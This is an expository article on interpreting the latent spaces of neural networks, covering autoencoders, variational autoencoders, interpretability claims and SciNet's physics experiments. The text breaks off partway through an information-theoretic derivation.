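# Interpreting the latent spaces of neural networks: bottleneck constraints, correlation maps and the limits of what they show

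## Latent spaces, bottlenecks and the black box

The latent space of a neural network is the set of values that a chosen internal layer can take. Each input, whether a photograph, a sentence or a row of measurements, becomes one point in that space. Each coordinate of the point is a latent unit, a number that the network computes from the input. Some networks contain a bottleneck, a constrained layer through which all information must pass. The layer may have few units, carry little information, keep its units statistically independent, tie them to labels, or allow only a few of them to be active at once. A bottleneck gives researchers a small part to examine in a network that is too large to read whole, and many describe examining it as opening the black box.

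### Layers, weights and activations

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another in stages, the layers. An image enters as the brightness of its pixels. Each unit in the next layer multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant of its own (the bias) and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. The result is the unit's activation:

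$$a_i = \varsigma\Big(\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j + b_i\Big)$$

Here $x_j$ are the incoming numbers, $w_{ij}$ the weights, $b_i$ the bias and $\varsigma$ the nonlinear function. A common choice for $\varsigma$ is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. Dawid, Arnold and colleagues (2022) explain in *Modern applications of machine learning in quantum sciences* that without a nonlinear function, all the layers together would amount to one multiplication and one addition.

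The weights start at random values. A training algorithm then calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, which measures the network's error on examples, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After many repetitions, the weights are fixed and the network uses the same ones for every input. A latent space is a space of activations, which still differ from input to input.

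Anyone with a trained network's file can print every weight in it, but the network is still a black box in the sense that people lack a short, usable description of it. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, note that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. After training, its owners have a complete record of its weights and operations, yet they cannot say how it tells a cat from a dog except by pointing to those weights. Lillicrap and Kording explain this in terms of compressibility. Three rules are enough for unbeatable tic-tac-toe, although 255,168 different games are possible, but nobody has found a short set of rules for Go. A network that recognises objects has absorbed a great many details about how things look, and these may not reduce to rules at all. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience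 on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) is more optimistic, arguing that some description shorter than the full list of weights and activations should exist, though perhaps not a satisfying one.

Small networks can be transparent. In a network with a single layer and no nonlinear function, the size of a weight shows how important its input is, provided that the inputs are on a common scale. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) had a language model write the weights of small networks directly, without any training. The best of the three models they compared produced networks that were fully accurate on unseen examples of 13 algorithmic tasks. The network for the greatest common divisor repeats a block of three ReLU units 1,000 times. A fresh session of the model could rebuild working versions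 of all 13 networks from descriptions of at most 200 words. The results were weaker for language, where there is no known algorithm to copy. At recognising paraphrases, the networks did worse than always giving the most common answer. Readable weights are therefore available mainly for problems that somebody already knows how to solve. In large trained networks, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), people still specify how models learn but not what they learn.

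### Autoencoders and reconstruction error

The simplest network with a bottleneck is the autoencoder, whose training target is its own input. It has two parts. The encoder, written $f$, maps an input $x$ to a point $z = f(x)$ in the latent space, and the decoder, written $g$, maps that point back to an approximation of the input, $g(f(x))$. The gap between the input and this approximation is the reconstruction error. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) gives the usual measure for continuous data, the mean squared error. Over $M$ training examples the loss is

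$$L_{\text{AE}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big\lVert x_i - g(f(x_i))\big\rVert^2$$

where the double bars with the square mean: subtract the two images pixel by pixel, square each difference and add them up.

A network that copied its input would reduce this loss to zero but would be useless. According to *Representation Learning* (2012), something in the design or the loss has to prevent copying. The most familiar way is to give the latent layer fewer units than the input has numbers. *An Introduction to Autoencoders* (Michelucci, 2022) shows the effect on 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. With 8 latent units, a 4 was reconstructed as a 9 and a 2 as something like a 3. With 16, the reconstructions were imperfect but nearly always legible, and with 64 they were much better.

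### A square with two properties

A much simpler set of images helps to define the terms precisely. Suppose that each image is 32 by 32 pixels and shows one white square on a black background. The square's side is 4, 6, 8, 10 or 12 pixels long, and its centre lies at one of 17 horizontal positions, one pixel apart. Its vertical position never changes, so there are 85 different images. Two numbers, the square's side length and its horizontal position, determine all 1,024 pixel values in each image.

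Size and horizontal position are the factors of variation of this data set, the quantities assumed to have generated the data. A known property is a quantity that somebody measures or labels independently of the network. Size and position are also known properties here, because whoever drew the squares can write them down. The white area is a known property but not a further factor of variation, since it follows from the size. Known properties and factors of variation differ more in real data, where a hospital, for example, may record a patient's age but not the process that shaped the scan.

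An autoencoder that compresses the squares to two latent units, with one layer of 100 units on either side of the bottleneck, has more than 200,000 weights and biases. That is far too many to read, but its latent space is a plane that anyone can plot, with each of the 85 images as a point. Bottlenecks are appealing mostly because the latent space is so much easier to inspect than the weights.

The loss, however, is computed from pixels, so a property such as size or position affects it only through the pixels it changes. If the decoder draws a square of side 8 one pixel too far to the right, 8 pixels are wrong at the left edge and 8 at the right, so the squared error is 16. If it draws the square in the right place but with side 10, the squared error is 36. Training will push harder to correct the size mistake than the position mistake, simply because the size mistake affects more pixels.

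A low loss also doesn't mean that one latent unit follows size and the other position. *Independently Controllable Features* (Bengio, Thomas and colleagues, 2017) explains that any reversible transformation of the latent values leaves the reconstruction error unchanged if the decoder undoes it. The decoder can therefore reconstruct the image equally well whether two latent units hold size and position separately or hold their sum and difference. The paper also describes an experiment similar to this example, in which four actions pushed a small square up, down, left or right. An autoencoder trained on reconstruction alone reproduced the images properly but did not separate the square's two coordinates in its latent units. When a term was added to reward latent units for changing one at a time under particular actions, two of the four units came to follow the vertical coordinate and two the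 horizontal one.

### Variational autoencoders

An ordinary autoencoder maps each input to a single point in the latent space. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE), which maps each input to a range of nearby points instead. For every latent unit $j$, the encoder outputs a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$, which together describe a bell curve of possible values. The network draws one value at random from each curve, and the decoder must reconstruct the input from these values, even though they vary from one draw to the next.

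Left to itself, training would shrink the blur to nothing and spread the clouds as far apart as it liked. A second term in the loss prevents this by charging for any departure from a fixed reference distribution, the prior, which is usually a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every unit:

$$L_{\text{VAE}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[-\log p(x|z)\big]}_{\text{reconstruction error}} + \underbrace{D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z|x)\,\Vert\,p(z)\big)}_{\text{penalty}}$$

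This is the loss for one input, which training averages over the data. Here $q(z|x)$ is the cloud that the encoder produces, $p(z)$ is the prior, and $p(x|z)$ is the probability that the decoder assigns to the true input, given the latent values. If the decoder's output is a bell curve of fixed width around each pixel value, the reconstruction term is the squared error again, up to a scale and a constant.

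The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is the average, over values drawn from $q$, of the logarithm of $q$ divided by $p$. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. For bell curves Kingma and Welling derive a formula that needs no sampling:

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j\big(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \log\sigma_j^2\big)$$

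A unit with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every input adds nothing to the penalty, but it also carries no information about the input, since its distribution is the same for every square. A unit that places a particular square at 2 with a standard deviation of 0.1 adds about 3.8. Training therefore makes a unit more precise only where this improves the reconstruction by more than it adds to the penalty. Kingma and Welling found that superfluous latent units did not lead to overfitting (a good fit to the training images and a poor one to new images), and attributed this to the penalty. They also trained VAEs with only two latent units on digits and on faces and laid out the decoder's images across the latent plane, an early example of interpreting a latent space by eye.

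### Correlation, mutual information and seeds

To compare a latent unit with a known property one needs a number for how closely they go together. The usual choice is the Pearson correlation, the covariance of the two quantities divided by the product of their standard deviations:

$$r = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(z, s)}{\sigma_z\,\sigma_s}$$

The correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1. At −1 the points lie exactly on a falling straight line, at 1 they lie exactly on a rising one, and at 0 there is no straight-line trend. Dawid and colleagues reproduce a good example from physics. The data are configurations of the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down, and the known property is the magnetisation, the average direction of the magnets. The latent value of an autoencoder trained on these configurations, plotted against the magnetisation, follows a nearly straight line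 that bends only near one end.

Pearson correlation misses relations that are not straight. Suppose that the square can stand at five positions, numbered −2 to 2 and equally frequent, and that a latent unit holds the square of that number: 4, 1, 0, 1, 4. The correlation is exactly 0, although the unit gives away the distance from the centre. Mutual information catches such cases. It measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other, in bits if the logarithm has base 2:

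$$I(z;s) = \sum_{z,s} p(z,s)\,\log_2\frac{p(z,s)}{p(z)\,p(s)}$$

Mutual information is zero only if the two quantities are independent. In the example it is about 1.5 bits, out of the 2.3 bits needed to identify one of five positions. The difference is the information needed to tell left from right. Mutual information measures the strength of a relation but not its direction or shape, and it has to be estimated when the quantities are continuous.

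These numbers describe one trained network, and another training run can give different ones. The starting weights, the order of the examples and, in a VAE, the random draws all vary by chance. A seed is a number that fixes these choices, so using the same seed on the same software and hardware should repeat a run. *Understanding understanding* (2020) notes that different starting conditions or a different order of examples leave a network with different weights. In the squares example, the first latent unit's value might increase with the square's size under one seed, but decrease as the square moves right under another.

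### Built-in and added bottlenecks

Researchers use bottlenecks in two ways, and the same plot means something different in each. A built-in bottleneck is part of the network that does the task, so every output depends on what passed through it. Dawid and colleagues include autoencoders, whose task is reconstruction, and networks deliberately given a narrow layer. Concept bottleneck models, which predict named concepts and then compute their answer from them, are also in this group.

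Researchers can also add a bottleneck after a network has been trained. They record the activations of one of its layers on many inputs, then train a second network, with its own bottleneck, to reproduce them. The reconstruction error is $\lVert a - g(f(a))\rVert^2$, where $a$ stands for the recorded activations, so it compares activations rather than pixels. Sparse autoencoders are the best-known example. *Weight Oracles* (2026) lists them among the methods that extract structure from activations, and Barez and colleagues likewise distinguish them from methods that build interpretability into the network.

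A network that has to answer whether any part of the square lies in the right half of the image needs only the location of the square's right-hand edge, which is the square's position plus half its size. A built-in bottleneck of one unit would be enough, and a unit that held the edge's location would correlate with both size and position without encoding either one separately. Alternatively, an ordinary network with 200 hidden units could learn the task, and an autoencoder with two latent units could then learn to compress those 200 activations. The latent units might well recover size and position separately, if the hidden layer still contains both. But the original network never computed its answer from those latent units, and it may use information that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

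## What it would mean to gain insight from a bottleneck

Researchers who report that they can interpret a latent space may be making any of five claims. Roughly in order of strength, they are:

1. Sufficiency: a certain number of latent units is enough for the task.
2. Association: the value of a unit varies with a known property.
3. Separation: each unit follows one known property and no other.
4. Generation: the units are the factors of variation that produced the data.
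5. Use: the network's output depends on the unit in the way that the unit's label implies.

### How the claims come apart

Two latent units are enough for the images of squares, because a size and a position determine every pixel. The reconstruction error can show this without anyone examining what the units encode. Suppose the only recorded property is the time of day when each square was drawn. Two units are still enough, but neither varies with the time. Even if size is recorded too, an encoder could wind the latent plane into a spiral, so that a unit rises with size for some squares and falls with it for others. A decoder could unwind the spiral and reconstruct the images just as accurately.

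It is easy to find an association between a unit and a property of the input, and to read too much into it. For example, one unit might hold the sum of size and position, and another might hold size minus position. Over the 85 squares, both units would have a correlation of 0.5 with size, and their correlations with position would be 0.87 and −0.87. The first unit does vary with position, but calling it the position unit would be a mistake, because a larger square in the same place also raises its value.

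Separation depends on which properties the researcher has listed. The locations of a square's left-hand and right-hand edges determine the image just as well as its size and position do. If the researcher lists only the two edges and each unit holds one of them, the units match the list perfectly. But whoever drew the squares chose a size and a position, so the units are not the factors that generated the data. To show that units are the generating factors, a researcher has to know or assume something about where the data came from, because the data alone do not determine those factors (a later section gives the proof).

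A latent unit can match a generating factor exactly and still have no effect on the network's output. For example, an autoencoder with three latent units might encode size in two of them and position in the third. If the decoder gives zero weight to one of the size units, changing that unit does not change the picture.

These claims are ordered mostly by how much evidence they need. Sufficiency needs an error curve, association and separation need measured properties, generation needs knowledge of the data's origin, and use needs some way of telling what happens to the output when the unit changes. The order is not strictly logical, because use does not require generation. For example, a unit that encodes the position of a square's right-hand edge can change the output exactly as its label implies, even though nobody drew the squares by choosing edges.

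### What counts as an explanation

Researchers do not agree on which of these claims the word "interpretable" should cover. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found that machine learning papers used the word for several ideas, often without defining it, and argued that anyone who calls a model interpretable should say in which sense. He distinguished transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which covers anything else people can learn from a trained model, such as through captions, heat maps or examples that the model treats as similar.

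Lipton divides transparency into three kinds. A model is simulatable if a person could work through every calculation from input to output in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for instance whether it provably arrives at a single solution. Ten years later, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls interpretability ill-defined and sorts models by the same three kinds of transparency.

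The autoencoder for squares does poorly by these standards. Nobody could work through its 200,000 weights by hand, and its training is not guaranteed to reach a single solution. If its two units separate size from position, that layer is decomposable, but the encoder and decoder are no easier to interpret.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in terms a human can understand. They complain that much of the field assumes researchers will know an interpretable model when they see one, and propose testing interpretability through experiments with people instead. In forward simulation, a person receives an explanation and an input and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and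 says what would need to change for the model to give a different one.

Forward simulation is too easy a test for an autoencoder, because anyone who knows that the network copies its input can predict the output without an explanation. A harder test would be to predict the decoder's output from the two latent values alone, or to say which unit to change, and by how much, to move the square three pixels to the right.

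Any such test also needs a baseline. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes a two-phase forward-simulation experiment that tests whether explanations improve predictions, with both people and language models as the predictors. Using language models in place of people makes such studies cheaper, but according to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), the models can bypass the explanation.

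Correct predictions do not show that an explanation is right. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, discusses COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin objects that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses race could reproduce many of the scores even if COMPAS used only age and criminal history. She would call such models "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations. A label on a latent unit can be wrong for the same reason. If most of the large squares were on the right, a unit that held only position would predict size fairly well and could be mislabelled as a size unit.

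In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) turn this objection into a definition. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain networks by their internal computations. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful only if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer. According to the companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), an explanation must therefore concern the network itself, refer to things that exist inside it, trace a causal chain step by step instead of reporting correlations, and make predictions that could turn out false. Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding closely with compression, but add that a zip file is no easier to understand than the file it compresses. Likewise, a bottleneck's sufficiency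 shows that the compression works, but not that the result is easier to understand.

Compression does make checking easier, as Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, explain. They argue that a user's ability to predict a model's output is "essential (but not enough)". One difficulty is the number of cases. There are $2^{100}$ different black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels, or about $10^{30}$, and nobody could check a prediction for each. Now suppose that a compressed layer $Z$ satisfies

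$$I(Y;X\mid Z)=0$$

where $X$ is the input and $Y$ the output. The formula states that once the user knows $Z$, the input provides no further information about the output. The user can then forget the pixels and check predictions from $Z$, which has far fewer possible values.

Barbiero and colleagues add two more conditions. The variables in $Z$ must match the meaning of the user's words for them, so that "red" in the model applies to the things a person would call red. The model must also be one the user can reason about. For example, a user who can reason only about linear relations needs a linear model. A narrow layer helps with the counting problem but does not by itself satisfy either condition.

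### A network that answers questions

*Discovering physical concepts with neural networks* (Iten, Metger and colleagues, 2020) presents SciNet, the best-known attempt to get scientific insight from a bottleneck. SciNet is modelled on a simplified picture of how physicists work. A physicist who watches a particle move at constant speed and writes down its starting position and speed can predict its position at any later time without going back to the observations.

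SciNet divides this procedure between two networks. The encoder $E$ turns an observation $o$, such as a series of positions, into a few latent values. The decoder $D$ receives these values together with a question $q$, such as a time, and returns an answer:

$$a = D\big(E(o),\,q\big)$$

Each training example consists of an observation, a question and the correct answer. SciNet only has to keep what it needs to answer the questions, whereas an ordinary autoencoder must keep whatever it needs to rebuild its input. The choice of questions therefore influences what the latent units hold. SciNet's loss has the same two parts as that of a variational autoencoder, with the penalty multiplied by a factor that Iten and colleagues set separately for each experiment. All the data came from simulations.

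SciNet is one of the few cases in which the number of latent units has a proven meaning. The proof requires a smooth decoder, meaning that small changes in the latent values cause small changes in the answer. Without this condition, one unit would always be enough, because a single real number can hold unlimited information. For instance, the unit could take a different value from 1 to 85 for each of the 85 squares, and a sufficiently erratic decoder could turn each value into the right picture.

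Suppose that the observations can vary in $n$ independent ways, and that the correct answers to some set of questions together reveal all of them. These answers then fill an $n$-dimensional region. If the network has fewer than $n$ latent units, a smooth decoder cannot cover this region, just as a smooth curve cannot cover a sheet of paper, so some answers must be wrong. The network therefore needs at least $n$ latent units to answer all the questions correctly.

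### Two units for one qubit, six for two

Iten and colleagues used this to count the degrees of freedom of a quantum system. A qubit is the quantum counterpart of a bit. Describing a pure state of $n$ qubits (a state with no added uncertainty) takes $2\times 2^n-2$ real numbers, so two for one qubit and six for two. SciNet was not given this formula. Its observation consisted of the outcome probabilities of a fixed set of randomly chosen measurements, 10 for one qubit and 30 for two. The question described another measurement, and the network had to predict the probability of its outcome.

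In tests with zero to five latent units for one qubit and zero to nine for two qubits, the prediction error dropped as the width increased to two units and six units respectively, matching the theory. With measurements that leave part of the state undetermined, the error remained high however many units the network had, so plotting error against width can also reveal that the observations are incomplete.

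This is good evidence for sufficiency, though reading the number off the curve takes some judgement. For one qubit, the error fell slightly again between two units and three. Iten and colleagues attribute this to the geometry of the qubit's states, which form the surface of a sphere. Any description of a sphere by two numbers includes an angle that jumps from 360 degrees back to 0. A network computes a continuous function and can only approximate the jump, so it makes large errors nearby. Someone who didn't know quantum theory would have to decide whether the large drop at two units or the small one at three gave the right count.

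The experiment supports none of the stronger claims. Iten and colleagues note that the same jump makes it hard to interpret what the units hold. They also trained three networks at each width and kept the one with the lowest error on the test data. This is a reasonable way to find out what a given width can achieve, but it hides how much the three networks differed.

### A pendulum and a collision

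In the pendulum experiment the observation was a series of 50 positions over five seconds, and the question was a time up to ten seconds from the start. The position of a damped pendulum is

$$x(t)=A_0\,e^{-bt/2m}\cos(\omega t),\qquad \omega=\sqrt{\frac{\kappa}{m}}\sqrt{1-\frac{b^2}{4m\kappa}}$$

where $\kappa$ is the spring constant and $b$ the damping factor. The amplitude $A_0$ and the mass $m$ stayed fixed, while $\kappa$ ranged from 5 to 10 and $b$ from 0.5 to 1. Iten and colleagues gave SciNet three latent units. After training, one unit followed the damping factor almost linearly and hardly responded to the spring constant, a second did the reverse, and the third stayed nearly constant. The predictions were off by less than 2% of the amplitude.

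The idle third unit supports sufficiency, and the other two support association and separation. The label on the second unit is less certain. The article says in one place that this unit holds the frequency and in another that it holds the spring constant $\kappa$. The two are nearly interchangeable here, because the frequency is the square root of $\kappa$ apart from a damping correction of less than 3%. If $\kappa$ is spread evenly between 5 and 10, its correlation with its square root is 0.999, so a plot over this range can hardly show which one the unit holds.

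Generation also holds, up to such changes of scale, but only because Iten and colleagues varied $\kappa$ and $b$ independently. That choice also lends some support to use. Because the data include every combination of damping and spring constant in the range, setting the two units to any pair of values they can take produces the latent point of a real pendulum, for which the decoder is known to answer accurately. If stiff springs had always come with strong damping, some pairs of values would correspond to no pendulum in the training data, and the error figure would not measure the decoder's accuracy for them.

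The collision experiment shows use without generation. One particle circles on the end of a rod until a free particle hits it. SciNet received data on both particles from before the collision, along with a question that gave a time and the free particle's path afterwards. It had to predict where the rotating particle would be at that time. The value of its single latent unit turned out to follow the total angular momentum, a measure of rotation that the collision leaves unchanged. The errors stayed below 4% of the rod's length, even with noisy data.

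The simulation varied the speed of rotation, the path of the free particle and its velocity after the collision. It did not sample angular momentum directly, but the first two variables determine its value before the collision. The unit therefore holds the right combination of generating factors for this question, and the decoder receives no other information about the motion before the collision. For a physicist, finding this combination is arguably more interesting than recovering the separate factors, because a conserved quantity makes the prediction possible. But the bottleneck's width of one unit was also a choice, and it left no room to represent anything else.

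### The Sun and Mars

SciNet is best known for an experiment that Iten and colleagues compare to Copernicus's discovery. Given an observation of two angles, the directions of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth, SciNet had to predict both angles for the following weeks, 20 at first and 50 later in training. The training data came from 3,665 simulated weekly observations covering Copernicus's lifetime, with circular orbits for both planets.

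Here the latent values change with time. Iten and colleagues let the network update its two latent units each week only by adding a constant to each. The network learned each unit's constant, which stayed the same every week. Both planets advance by equal steps as seen from the Sun, but Mars moves irregularly as seen from the Earth and sometimes appears to go backwards. The network's predictions were accurate to within 0.4% of a full circle, and its two units held linear combinations of the Earth's and Mars's angles as seen from the Sun.

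Separation fails in this case because mixtures of the two angles also satisfy the restriction. Suppose the angles as seen from the Sun, $\phi_E$ and $\phi_M$, grow by constants $c_E$ and $c_M$ each week. A unit that stores $\alpha\phi_E+\beta\phi_M$ then grows by $\alpha c_E+\beta c_M$, which is also a constant. A decoder can recover both angles from any two different combinations of this kind. In the article's own summary of the experiment, SciNet stores the angles of the Earth and Mars in its two units, but the plots show mixtures of them.

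Each unit is associated with the planets' angles around the Sun, since it varies with them. Together, the units contain the same information as the two generating factors, although neither unit is itself one of those factors. SciNet arrived at this representation without receiving any angle measured from the Sun, but the restriction to constant steps favoured the description in which planets move uniformly. In this simulation, that description used angles measured from the Sun.

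Li, Gu and Wu (2024), in *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning*, removed the requirement that the latent values change in constant steps. They let a second network learn a differential equation for the change instead. They also tested different numbers of latent units, whereas Iten and colleagues had set the number at two. The loss was much lower with two units than with one, and only slightly lower still with three or four, so they settled on two. In the equation the network learned, the latent values changed at a constant rate, and the units again held linear combinations of the angles as seen from the Sun. This Sun-centred representation therefore does not depend on imposing uniform motion in advance. The units still did not separate the angles, even though the loss included a penalty meant to make the units independent.

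### Quantities nobody has named

Iten and colleagues state that the textbook variables appeared under the assumption of uncorrelated sampling, and that separating variables that are correlated in the data would need further criteria. They also report that they did not select examples according to whether SciNet worked on them. This makes the four successes more convincing, since no failed examples are missing from the article, although physicists already knew the answer in every example. Their statement about selection does not cover how they chose the best of three runs for the qubits or the settings for each experiment.

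Iten and colleagues expect that such networks might find entirely new representations in more complicated cases, but they concede that it remains challenging to get human insight from them. Dawid and colleagues make the related point that researchers can only compare an autoencoder's latent units with quantities they already suspect are important. In the Sun and Mars example, someone had to think of plotting the units against angles measured from the Sun.

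One way round this is to look for a formula that connects the unit to the raw input. Wetzel, Melko and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symmetry Invariants and Conserved Quantities by Interpreting Siamese Neural Networks*, trained networks to decide whether two observations belong together. A Siamese network applies the same function $f$ to both observations and compares the results. In their design $f$ ends in a single unit, and the output depends only on the squared difference:

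$$F(x,x')=\operatorname{sigmoid}\!\Big(w\,\big(f(x)-f(x')\big)^2+b\Big)$$

The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. In one experiment, two observers in relative motion each recorded the time and place of an event, and the network predicted from these two observations whether they had recorded the same event. It was right about 92% of the time on new pairs.

Wetzel and colleagues then fitted polynomials in the time $t$ and the coordinates $x$, $y$ and $z$ to the value of the unit. Polynomials of degree one explained almost none of its variation, and polynomials of degree two explained 99%. Four terms dominated the result:

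$$f\approx 88\,(-t^2+x^2+y^2+z^2)-60$$

The expression in brackets is the spacetime interval of special relativity, which is the same for all observers. Nobody had put the interval on a list of known properties, but recognising it required knowledge of relativity. The method also depends on the formula being short.

Wetzel and colleagues checked the result by training again on data in which every event had the same interval. If the task depends on the interval, a network should then do little better than guessing, and accuracy on new pairs did fall to 57%, where chance is 50%. The network could not find a substitute for the interval. They warn that this does not prove that none exists, because a network too weak to learn another invariant would fail in the same way.

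In Wetzel and colleagues' second experiment, the network had to decide whether two observations of a particle orbiting a centre of attraction belonged to the same path. Its bottleneck unit followed the angular momentum, and a polynomial fit explained 99% of the variation. But energy is also conserved along the path, and when they held the angular momentum fixed, the unit correlated with the energy instead. The quantity a unit follows may therefore not be the only one that would serve the task.

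Regression works if the quantity can be written as a short formula in terms that physicists already use. Where no such formula exists, researchers can still test whether people learn from what a network has found. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) cites research on AlphaZero, a program that plays chess better than any human. By interpreting its strategies, researchers identified new chess concepts that grandmasters can learn from. This comes close to what Doshi-Velez and Kim regard as the most direct evidence, an experiment in which experts use an explanation in their own field and do better because of it.

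## Limiting the number of latent units and the information they carry

The easiest way to constrain a latent layer is to limit its width, the number of latent units. Researchers know exactly what effect this has in a linear autoencoder, whose units apply no nonlinear function. In other networks, how much information each unit carries matters as much as the number of units.

### Linear autoencoders and principal components

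The encoder of a linear autoencoder is a matrix $W_1$ that turns an input into $k$ latent values, and the decoder is a matrix $W_2$ that turns them back. If the inputs are the columns of a matrix $X$, with every measurement shifted so that its mean is zero, the loss is

$$\lVert X - W_2W_1X\rVert^2$$

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. No other linear method reconstructs the data with a smaller total squared error from the same number of values, as Plaut (2018) notes in *From Principal Subspaces to Principal Components with Linear Autoencoders*. The autoencoder minimises the same error, so with $k$ units it learns the subspace spanned by the first $k$ principal directions, but not the directions themselves. As Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019) explain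 in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, this is because the loss depends only on the product $W_2W_1$. Replacing $W_1$ by $GW_1$ and $W_2$ by $W_2G^{-1}$, for any invertible matrix $G$, leaves that product unchanged.

Suppose the inputs are people's heights and weights, each rescaled to have variance 1, with a correlation of 0.5. The first principal component is the sum of the two and accounts for 75% of the total variance. The second is their difference. A linear autoencoder with one latent unit has to store a multiple of the sum. With two units, it reproduces both measurements perfectly, and the units may hold height and weight, the sum and the difference, or any other two combinations that are not multiples of each other.

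A penalty on the squared weights, known as L2 regularisation, removes part of this freedom. Kunin and colleagues prove that the principal directions are then the left singular vectors of the decoder, so a standard factorisation of its weight matrix recovers them. But the individual units can still rotate into one another. Rotating two units whose encoder weights are at right angles leaves the sum of their squared weights unchanged, so a penalty that treats both units equally cannot favour one orientation over another.

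*Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* (2020) covers the case in which each unit $i$ has its own penalty weight $\lambda_i$. The same rotation then changes the encoder's share of the penalty by

$$(\lambda_i-\lambda_j)\big(\lVert w_j\rVert^2-\lVert w_i\rVert^2\big)\sin^2\theta$$

This is positive if the unit with the smaller $\lambda$ has the larger weights. Rotation now increases the loss, so the units align with the individual principal components.

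In the example, every training run that reached the minimum would then put the sum of height and weight in one unit and their difference in the other, apart from changes of sign. Neither axis is height or weight, because PCA chooses directions by variance, and the directions of greatest variance need not match the properties that people have names for.

The number of latent units in a linear autoencoder doesn't measure the number of factors of variation either. None of the 85 images of white squares from the earlier example is a weighted sum of the others. Subtracting the average image removes one dimension, so a linear autoencoder needs 84 latent units to reproduce all the images exactly, even though only two factors generated them.

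### How much one number can hold

A nonlinear autoencoder can manage with far fewer units, and in principle with one. Alternating the digits of two numbers stores both in a single number, so a size of 0.27 and a position of 0.81 become 0.2871. Real computers have limited precision, but a standard 32-bit number can still take about four billion different values, as Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021) point out in *Information Bottleneck*. According to *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018), a deep network without noise can encode its input in tiny variations of its activations and lose almost nothing, even when its later layers have fewer units.

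Iten and colleagues ruled out such codes for SciNet by requiring a smooth decoder, but their proof concerns inputs that vary continuously. Such codes are still possible with a finite data set. Suppose the squares are numbered from 1 to 85 so that the position runs from left to right for side 4, from right to left for side 6, and so on. Squares with consecutive numbers then differ by one pixel in position or one step in size. A fairly smooth decoder can reproduce this sequence, so one latent unit would be enough for all 85 images. The missing dimension would show up only on new images, such as squares of side 5 at every position.

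Noise is a stricter limit. If a unit's values have standard deviation $S$ and the network adds bell-shaped noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the unit can carry at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\Big(1+\frac{S^2}{\sigma^2}\Big)\ \text{bits}$$

Identifying one of 85 equally frequent squares takes 6.4 bits. A single unit can carry that much only if its spread is about 85 times the noise. Two units can carry the same total if one encodes the 17 positions with a spread of about 17 times the noise and the other encodes the five sizes with a spread of about 5 times the noise. Noise limits how much information the layer carries, regardless of how many units share it.

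The smallest sufficient width can also be larger than the number of factors. A square that travels round a closed ring has one factor, its angle. The value of a single unit would have to jump somewhere on the ring, as with the spherical states of the qubit, while two units can follow the circle continuously. A drop in the error at two units could therefore mean one factor on a ring, two on a plane, or three if the network has encoded two of them in one unit. The error curve shows how many units are enough for a particular encoder, decoder and data set, which is weak evidence about how many factors generated the data.

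### Putting a price on information

A variational autoencoder adds noise to its latent units and charges for their precision. The β-VAE multiplies this charge by a factor $\beta$, as SciNet does:

$$L_{\beta} = \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[-\log p(x|z)\big] + \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z|x)\,\Vert\,p(z)\big)$$

With $\beta=1$, this is the ordinary VAE. A larger $\beta$ reduces the information that the latent layer carries but makes the reconstruction worse. The penalty also tends to align the units with particular axes, and the next section explains why.

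To see why the penalty limits information, average it over all the inputs and write $q(z)$ for the average of all their clouds in the latent space. The result splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z|x)\,\Vert\,p(z)\big) = I(x;z) + D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z)\,\Vert\,p(z)\big)$$

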